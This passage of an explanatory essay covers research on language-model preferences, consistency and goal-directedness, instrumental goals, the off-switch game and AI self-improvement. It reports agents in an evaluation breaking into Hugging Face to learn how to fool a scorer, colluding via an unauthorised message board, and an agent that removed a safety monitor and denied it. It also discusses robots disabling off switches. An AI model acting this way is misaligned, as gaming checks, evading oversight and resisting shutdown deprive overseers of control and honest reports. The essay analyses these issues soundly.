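where μ is an investment's expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models had a positive β, but the highest was nearly four times the lowest. Take a safe investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. At the β of Qwen 3 (8B), 0.0031, the risky investment is worth 7.8 and the safe one 4.6. At the β of Ministral 3 (8B), 0.0114, the risky one is worth −3.6 and the safe one 3.6. A customer who left the choice to a model would get a different portfolio depending on which model it was.

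Developers can change this attitude. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0045, and its choices on new investments implied a β of 0.00456. The retrained model also treated identical options almost equally. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. Retraining can therefore change a language model's preferences even when they are consistent.

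Reasoning before answering seems to make language models' choices more consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the reasoning versions satisfied the axioms more often. They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When choosing between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook the sum. It also used stated probabilities without distorting them and showed little sign of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

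Qwen3-4B was less consistent when buying and selling. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, but the model did the reverse. If someone would pay $6 for a mug and sell it for $5, a trader could use them as a money pump by repeatedly selling them the mug and buying it back. A person with the usual human habit would just keep what they have. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask modest prices.

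Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. An agent that prefers the known odds whichever colour of ball wins the unknown bet has no consistent probabilities, because it would have to give each of two colours less than a 50% chance. The model's choices also changed drastically when the researchers asked it to adopt an emotion. It almost never gambled when told to adopt fear, and it accepted more gambles that lose money on average when told to adopt anger. A model that obeys the axioms under one prompt may therefore show quite different preferences under another.

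Both studies found oddities in choices over time. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people often do, so its impatience was greatest over short delays. Suppose an agent values a payment *t* months away at 1/(1 + 0.25t) of its size. Offered $1,000 now or $1,200 in a month, it takes the $1,000, because the later payment is worth only $960 to it. If both payments are a year further away, it prefers to wait for the $1,200, because the payments are worth $250 and $282. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. The constant discount factor used in reinforcement learning never causes such a reversal. More strangely, Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer delays, although a larger version needed more, as one would expect.

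### Working for a preferred outcome

A preference that a model reports in a questionnaire may not affect anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking models for free-text answers, for example about which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the choices were still hypothetical.

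Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for prizes they prefer. A better prize justifies more effort, so a model with effort to spare should try harder for a prize it ranks highly.

The researchers first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, rank outcomes in four categories. Three were about saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries, and different animals. The fourth was government policies. The rankings were highly consistent. Fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and category.

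The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and for one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which version was better, without seeing the outcome at stake. They compared 8,400 pairs, each in both orders.

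Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt. A win rate of 50% means that the change made no difference:

| First version | Second version | Win rate of first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to work hard | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
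| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' preferences had no detectable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas asking for effort helped in 25. The models were therefore not already doing their best, and the judges could probably recognise better work. But the judges may partly have rewarded length, since reports written after the request for effort were about 66 words longer.

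The prize could affect performance. Models did worse when success would fund harmful causes, which their developers had probably trained them to avoid. This may be a weak form of refusal, and it did not depend on a model's own ranking.

There are reasons to be cautious about the null result. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. In three of the four categories, even a low-ranked prize saved lives, so it might have been worth nearly as much effort as a high-ranked one. Preferences can also affect behavior other than writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A ranking may therefore influence what a model recommends without making it try harder.

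### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Agents on long tasks can also be inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. Recurring errors might mean that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, while errors that differ on every attempt suggest that it isn't pursuing any goal effectively. They split the error into two parts:

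error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. In the programming tasks, passing a test counts as 1 and failing as 0. If a model fails a test with probability *q*, its error is *q*, its squared bias is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Here are three imaginary models that each take ten tests many times:

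| Behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test one time in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Fails each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities. Other versions gave similar results.

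Their firmest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Part of the reason may be that harder questions take longer, so they also compared answers to the same question. Longer-than-usual answers were more error-incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

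The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as error-incoherent or more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. With larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

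Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* but doesn't change the bias. For the second model in the table, averaging nine attempts would reduce the variance from 0.09 to 0.01, and error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. But an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that badly specified training goals remain a danger, and may become the main source of error as models get better at pursuing them.

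### The dispute over the measure

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence". RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that this isn't what people usually mean by the word. A model that almost never fails and is extremely good at pursuing a goal can still have very high error-incoherence if its few failures are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has none. In the table above, the model that fails half the time is far less dependable than the one that fails a tenth of the time, but its error-incoherence is lower. Training that turned the first into the second would make it more reliable and also raise its error-incoherence.

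A 1976 essay warned against AI researchers naming something in their software after a human trait and then announcing discoveries about the trait, and one reader compared the paper to this mistake. Another suggested that coherence can usefully mean either how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, or how much the agent can coordinate in total. A company with ten employees may be more coherent in the first sense than a giant corporation, even though the corporation can do far more. Error-incoherence does not directly measure either kind of coherence.

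RobertM also argued that the results on size support the opposite conclusion. In most of the experiments, larger models were no more error-incoherent than smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The networks that imitated an algorithm are also poor evidence about wrong goals, because the small ones missed the target through lack of ability.

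A member of the research team replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence", and in their revised summary they describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". The researcher also pointed out that the team had not studied whether a model's errors within a single attempt are related. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about agents with bad goals, because an agent could choose a different harmful plan on each of ten attempts, giving it high error-incoherence, and still carry out each plan consistently.

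The finding about length still held after the revision, and the way error-incoherence is calculated doesn't explain it. Models failed more often on the multiple-choice questions that took longer, and in the simple case above more frequent failure *lowers* error-incoherence. But the finding may reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument can make only a few answers look plausible, whereas a long one can make almost any answer look plausible. Answers reached by long reasoning would then vary more, whichever model wrote them. In support of this explanation, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on the science questions for a given length of reasoning, although the larger ones answered more accurately.

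The total also combines failures that need different remedies. A programming agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, or never look for a fact it needed. Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or prompting the agent to gather information first, and seeing which errors disappear.

### Four separate properties

The experiments tested four different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another:

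| Property | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rankings | Mazeika and colleagues; Zhou and Ackerman; Ford and colleagues | Orderly choices between pairs, but contradictory prices |
| Choices under risk | Mazeika and colleagues; Buchanan and Foster; Tak and colleagues | Mostly consistent, but sensitive to position, extra options and emotional prompts |
| Motivation | Zhou and Ackerman | No sign that models work harder for what they prefer |
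| Steadiness over long tasks | Hägele and colleagues | Errors vary more as reasoning gets longer, with no clear effect of model size |

The first two are closest to what economists mean by rational choice. They matter most when a user leaves a decision open, such as which investment to choose. Motivation matters more for the fear that a model will pursue its own aims, and the evidence on motivation is one careful experiment on writing and translation. An agent could also work steadily towards an assigned goal for a whole day and still give contradictory prices for hotel rooms.

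None of these studies measured all four properties in the same model. The evidence on steadiness is also out of date, because it comes from models from mid-2025. An agent that can finish the day-long software tasks of 2026 must usually notice and correct its own mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues expected this kind of correction to reduce error-incoherence.

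## What the definition reveals and hides about advanced AI

Tests on current models can't settle how a far more capable system would act. Defining AI as goal-directed decision-making allows researchers to do some reasoning in advance, by asking which actions would help with a given goal and whether the same actions would help with many others. But this reasoning may describe an imaginary agent rather than the systems people build.

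### Steps that help with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems that maximise expected utility will develop certain "drives" unless their designers prevent it. In a passage quoted by Naudé, he lists efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the same idea as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it get something else. Consumers in economic models pursue money for the same reason, since it helps them get whatever they want to buy.

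Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its expected utility is 0.9. If it could disable the switch with a utility loss of 0.02, its expected utility would be 0.98. Disabling the switch would be the better choice even if the robot didn't fear death or value its own existence. The same calculation applies to any task the robot has to be running to complete.

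A similar argument applies to keeping options open. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among three other outcomes. If all rankings of the four outcomes are equally likely, being off ranks first in a quarter of them, so staying on is best for three-quarters of possible goals. With 99 other outcomes, staying on is best for 99% of possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version in 2021, for Markov decision processes with certain symmetries.

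The argument's weak point is its assumption about goals. Developers don't pick a machine's goals at random from all possible rankings, and they can train it to accept being switched off. The twitching robot from the debate about coherence has no use for money. Seizing resources can also take more effort than it's worth, as it would for someone who took over a dairy to get a pint of milk. For a weak agent, it is usually a poor plan because it would fail. The argument therefore applies more strongly to very capable agents, about which there is the least evidence.

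Bostrom's best-known illustration, from 2003, is a superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The machine isn't hostile to people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

Building a machine that satisfices, as Herbert Simon suggested people do, might not solve the problem. A machine that accepts any plan for making at least 100 paperclips might still pick one that covers the Earth in factories, because that plan also meets the target. The designer would have to limit the side effects as well as the number of paperclips, which would require listing the side effects that matter.

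### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists know this difficulty from contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare a wrongly specified objective to a contract that fails to cover every situation. Practically all contracts have such gaps, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing down every case would take too long, and courts can't verify some of what the parties care about.

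Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, knowing what the employer would want and expecting trouble for breaking things. Courts, customs and the worker's conscience supply terms that nobody wrote down. They conclude that AI systems will need some equivalent of this background, since designers can't specify a reward that covers everything.

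The comparison also gives a reason to be wary of strong incentives. Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between writing code and documenting it, and the work's value to the employer is the product of the hours spent on each. On a flat salary, the programmer splits the time evenly and produces a value of 25. If the employer pays a bonus for code alone, the programmer might spend nine hours on code and one on documentation, for a value of 9. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer in this position may do better with a weak bonus or none. Training on a reward resembles a very strong bonus, and anything the reward omits can be neglected in the same way.

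Employers use contracts to try to bring workers' existing interests into line with their own, whereas AI developers have some control over a system's goals in the first place. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about things like vases, and can usually predict what people would say about breaking one.

A contract for an AI system also involves more than two parties. The usual model has a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Naudé describes work by Wagner that adds a third party, the company that provides the AI. The user may be unable to tell whether a recommendation serves the user or the provider, and the AI processes information too fast for the user to check. Even a perfectly specified objective could be the wrong one for the user.

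### What the Hugging Face agents seemed to seek

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to use a specified flaw to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test.

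The evaluation organisation METR reached a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it.

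This is a clear case of instrumental goals. Nothing suggests that the agents valued breaking into computers for its own sake. Information about the scorer, help from other agents and control over the records of their own work were useful for getting a passing score. Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, but not which resources the agents would want.

The agents' beliefs matter as much as their goals. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents feared, so the answers they already had would have passed. An observer who assumed that the agents understood the scoring would have to conclude that they wanted something besides a pass, such as the contents of Hugging Face's computers. That conclusion would be wrong, because the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the check.

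The idea of an incomplete contract fits less well. The agents' instructions presumably left a great deal unsaid, but their written reasoning shows that, unlike the robot that has never heard of vases, they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Teaching a system the unwritten terms is not enough if something else influences its behaviour more.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the others. This is odd for an agent whose only goal is to pass its own task. They may have done it partly because some of them thought they had already ruined their chances and had little to lose. They might also have hoped that a general method of fooling the scorer would still let them pass. Or training may have given them a habit of helping a team. Only the first two explanations fit an agent maximising its own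 score, but all three would produce much the same messages.

About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most took no part, although many may never have found the board. METR's investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acts. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. METR is asking for better evidence about goals, which are central to the definition, although it includes no method for identifying them.

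### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that made the rational-agent definition standard, has become one of its best-known critics. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he objects to giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, because people will get the objective wrong, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to let anyone correct it, and the better it optimises, the more harm the error does.

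Russell's remedy is to give the machine the goal of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain about what they are. It would then treat people's choices as evidence of those preferences. In the 2017 paper *The Off-Switch Game*, he, Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it simply acts, the expected value is

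0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so on its own the machine should do nothing. But suppose it can propose the action to an owner who knows whether it is good. The owner allows it in the good case and vetoes it in the bad one, which gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The machine therefore prefers to leave the owner in charge, because it would lose 6 by disabling the veto. Like the traveller's traffic report, the owner's decision is valuable information, and the machine gets it only if the owner is free to refuse.

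This result depends on how sure the machine is and how reliable the owner is. The last column of this table assumes an owner who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time:

| Chance the action is good | Act without asking | Perfect owner may veto | Fallible owner may veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the owner never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than acting without asking, though its advantage disappears as the machine becomes certain. If the owner is fallible, a machine that is 90% sure does slightly better by not asking, which may be acceptable if its confidence is justified. But if the machine estimates the chance at 90% when it is really 60%, it will act without asking. It calculates an expected value of 7, but the true expected value is −2. Letting the fallible owner veto the action would have raised that to 3.2.

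With this remedy, designers no longer have to write down everything people want, but they must make sure the machine stays uncertain about what people want for as long as it could be wrong. This is an improvement when a machine makes a few large decisions and a person has time to consider each one. It helps less when an agent takes thousands of small actions an hour, or when its owner can't tell a good action from a bad one.

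What a machine learns from people may also, as with other learning, not carry over to new situations. Naudé cites simulations by Kuriksha in which agents that had learned how much to save while poor saved the wrong amount when moved to an environment where they were rich. Agents that had learned while rich also saved the wrong amount when they became poor. A machine could similarly learn people's preferences accurately in ordinary life and misjudge them in a situation nobody has been in before.

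In contract terms, the veto is a right to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how both parties' behavior changes depending on who holds this right. Russell's calculation gives the machine a reason to leave the right with its owner, whereas a worker usually accepts the employer's right because the law or the employer's position requires it.

### Small worlds and separate services

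Naudé doubts that expected utility can guide an AI system very far. Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to subjective probabilities, thought it suited only "small worlds", where you can always look before you leap because you can list in advance everything that might happen. In a large world, he said, there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. The airport traveller's world was very small, with only three outcomes, and it left out events such as strikes and volcanic eruptions.

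In March 2023, Naudé concluded that AI systems based on this theory are confined to narrow applications, such as chatbots and search engines, and that worries about conflicts between their goals and ours may therefore be less urgent. Savage's point about the theory still holds, since nobody can list every outcome of a week's work in an office, but the conclusion about AI has not held up well. Agents built on the same kind of model as those chatbots now work for hours on tasks whose complications nobody listed in advance, and nobody had listed the July break-in as a possible outcome. Like people, these agents manage without calculating expected utility over a complete set of outcomes, so a system that the formula only roughly describes need not share the formula's limits.

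Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that a collection of separate services can be highly capable, with each service doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check the designs. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do for its owner, without any of them having long-term plans for the world. Bostrom's paperclip machine would then be possible but unnecessary to build.

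The main counterargument is economic. Somebody has to choose which services to use and combine their results, and companies that use an AI agent for this will often work faster and more cheaply than those that use an employee. AI companies have put a great deal of effort into agents since 2025, but many of these agents still resemble Drexler's services in that each gets a particular task and stops when the task is over.

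The Hugging Face agents were of this kind. OpenAI gave each one a bounded task and meant to keep them apart, but they formed a large joint project anyway. Drexler had considered that separate systems might collude, and thought designers could prevent it by keeping the systems different and limiting what they could share. The July agents ran on several models, but they faced the same scorer, and many had an impossible task. According to METR, a single agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active. Dividing ability into services can reduce the danger, but only if the divisions hold when the services have a reason to cross them.

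### Values in prose

Even a machine that knew people's preferences perfectly might have the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. A preference shows which option someone chose but not why. Some values are hard to compare, which leads to the gaps in preferences that Aumann described. Preferences can also be ill-informed or change while a system is learning them.

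They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should have a say in setting them. For example, a patient with a cold may want antibiotics, and a good doctor explains why they wouldn't help. The doctor follows a standard that patients and doctors have reasons to accept in general, rather than weighing the patient's wish for pills against other people's dislike of resistant bacteria.

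A defender of preferences could say that the standard itself summarizes what people prefer once they have thought about it and taken everyone into account. That may be true, but these are not the preferences people reveal by clicking on the better of two answers, and someone still has to decide how to get from the clicks to the considered preferences. Standards have a different problem, because two good ones can conflict, and the system then needs some way to weigh them.

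AI companies have moved towards written standards. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". "Formal" here means official, not mathematical. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. This is the problem of the incomplete contract, and OpenAI's solution resembles the law's, which uses broad terms such as "reasonable care" instead of longer lists.

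Nobody can calculate an expected utility from the five values. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but that doesn't determine how much harm a faithful answer may do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A few are firm limits, and if one is absolute, meaning no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of crossing it, it violates the continuity condition and no ordinary utility function can represent it.

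Prose has its own weakness because the reader has to interpret it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Describing good behaviour also doesn't make a model behave well. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week earlier the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

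The goal-based definition is still useful here because training requires some way to tell better behaviour from worse. If a developer uses a person or another model to grade answers against the Spec, the grades become a reward. This reward is an attempt to measure how well answers match what the developer wants, as described in the Spec, so the earlier points about imperfect rewards apply to it.

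### Prediction, labour or capital

Many economists describe AI in a way that leaves goals entirely to people. *Prediction Machines* (2018), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and whatever they use alongside it becomes more valuable. For prediction, these complements include data and what the book calls judgment, meaning knowledge of how good or bad each outcome would be.

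Suppose a bank has to decide whether to block a card payment. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs $100, and blocking a genuine one costs $20 in lost goodwill. If p is the probability of fraud, the bank should block the payment when 100p is more than 20(1 − p), which means when p is above one in six. AI can supply the probabilities in an expected utility calculation, such as p, but people have to supply the utilities, which here are the $100 and $20 losses. If the lost goodwill is really worth $50, the threshold rises to one in three.

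This account fit the AI products of 2018 well, and it still explains why companies with cheap forecasts need people who know what matters. But an agent also carries out the decision, and a model trained on many examples of people's judgments can predict those too, a possibility that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recognised. Once a company lets a machine predict those judgments, it is no longer clear which part of the formula people control.

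Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about future AI. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a combination of chips, software, electricity and perhaps robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, including starting companies and learning new skills. He made four complaints.

Economists use "labor" for people and "capital" for machines, buildings and tools, and each word carries assumptions. A moulding machine does one job until somebody buys a different machine, and it never looks for a better opportunity. An AGI would not be human, but it could change jobs and look for better opportunities. Calling it capital encourages people to expect it to behave like the moulding machine.

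Byrnes's second complaint concerns equilibrium, the state in which supply matches demand at a stable price. When a population grows, wages don't collapse, because the newcomers find new things to do. When factories make more of a product, its cost usually falls as they gain experience. Byrnes thinks both effects would apply to AGI. Suppose an AI worker earns $50,000 a year for its owner and costs $40,000 a year. If each doubling of the number of AI workers cuts the cost by 20% and leaves their earnings unchanged, the cost falls to $32,000 after one doubling and $25,600 after two, and the annual profit on each worker grows from $10,000 to $24,400. Adding AI workers would make it more profitable to add others, so the market would have no equilibrium.

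His third complaint is that economists measure change by the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. A cheap technology could transform life without adding much to GDP, especially if regulation kept other sectors expensive. His fourth is that textbooks concentrate on trade that benefits both sides. They prove that trading is better than isolation, but a strong enough agent may do even better by killing people and taking what they have.

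Economists and others who replied to Byrnes disputed parts of this. They argued that supply can match demand at every moment even in a market that never stops growing, and that economists have long studied such growth. They also argued that earnings might fall, or costs rise, if chips or electricity ran short. Byrnes answered that no shortage would last, because intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen, as it does in the human brain. The critic replied that redesigning how machines compute could still take many steps that must happen one after another. This disagreement is more about speed than economics, and it matters because the result in the example above depends on the cost continuing to fall.

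One critic accepted that GDP leaves out a lot, such as the value of Wikipedia and unpaid housework, but argued that a technology that changed most industries would still show up in it. The complaint about trade is fair to introductory textbooks but less fair to economics as a whole. In Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, published in 1968, people steal when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Applied to AI, that theory supports Byrnes's worry, because expected punishment does little to deter an agent that is too powerful to catch or can discard its identity.

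The complaint about labour and capital seems the strongest, and some economists share it. Jakub Growiec proposes dividing production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether people or machines do the work. Others thought Byrnes was unfair because a growing number of economists study what very capable AI would do, and doubts that it will arrive soon are common throughout universities. Byrnes later apologised for the tone.

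In one exchange about whose goals an AI system serves, a critic argued that an economy needs final consumers, who want things for their own sake, and asked how machines could fill that role. Byrnes replied that an AI could want to cure cancer or build rockets, as some rich people do, and spend money on it. The critic answered that if an AI spends on behalf of its owner, the results still belong in the owner's accounts and the usual models work, and that they fail only if the AI spends according to its own preferences. So whether AI counts as a tool or as a new kind of participant in the economy depends partly on the facts about goals that researchers are trying to measure in language models.

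### AI that improves AI

Better decision-making helps with almost any goal, so an agent has an instrumental reason to improve itself. I. J. Good, who proposed the standard of type II rationality, suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2023 Naudé described conflict between AI's goals and ours as a danger that would arise if AI began to improve itself repeatedly, which it could not then do. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the danger can arise sooner, because the agents did not need to improve themselves to carry it out.

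Google DeepMind has made two statements about its own research that seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but adds that some parts of the work are becoming automatic, with humans still involved. On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. According to figures it cites from the October report, AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

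Both statements can be true. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time in a research project, and running experiments and deciding what to try take the rest. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 82% as long as before. Even instant coding would save only 20% of the time. AI could also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if each advance is harder than the last and the laboratory would have slowed down without the help. "Recursive self-improvement" in Kavukcuoglu's sense is much weaker than in Good's, because people still choose the direction. The interview came after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, so he may have had more recent results in mind. He may also have had a reason to sound impressive.

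The process the laboratory describes resembles Drexler's services more than Omohundro's self-improving agent. Drexler expected people who wanted better products to automate AI research one task at a time. The company has the goal of improving AI, and the models contribute because the company assigns them the work. A feedback loop doesn't require an agent that wants to improve itself, so the absence of such an agent doesn't guarantee that progress will stay slow.

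Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each improvement accelerates research and how much harder the next one is to find. Neither rate can be inferred from the share of code that AI writes. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and makes research 20% faster. If the next improvement is 30% harder, it takes 12 × 1.3/1.2 = 13 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping. If it is only 10% harder, it takes 11 months, and the one after that takes about 10. If these rates continued, the waiting times would total less than 144 months, however many improvements there were. This is the simplest form of Good's explosion, though in reality something such as the supply of chips or the length of experiments would presumably interrupt it.
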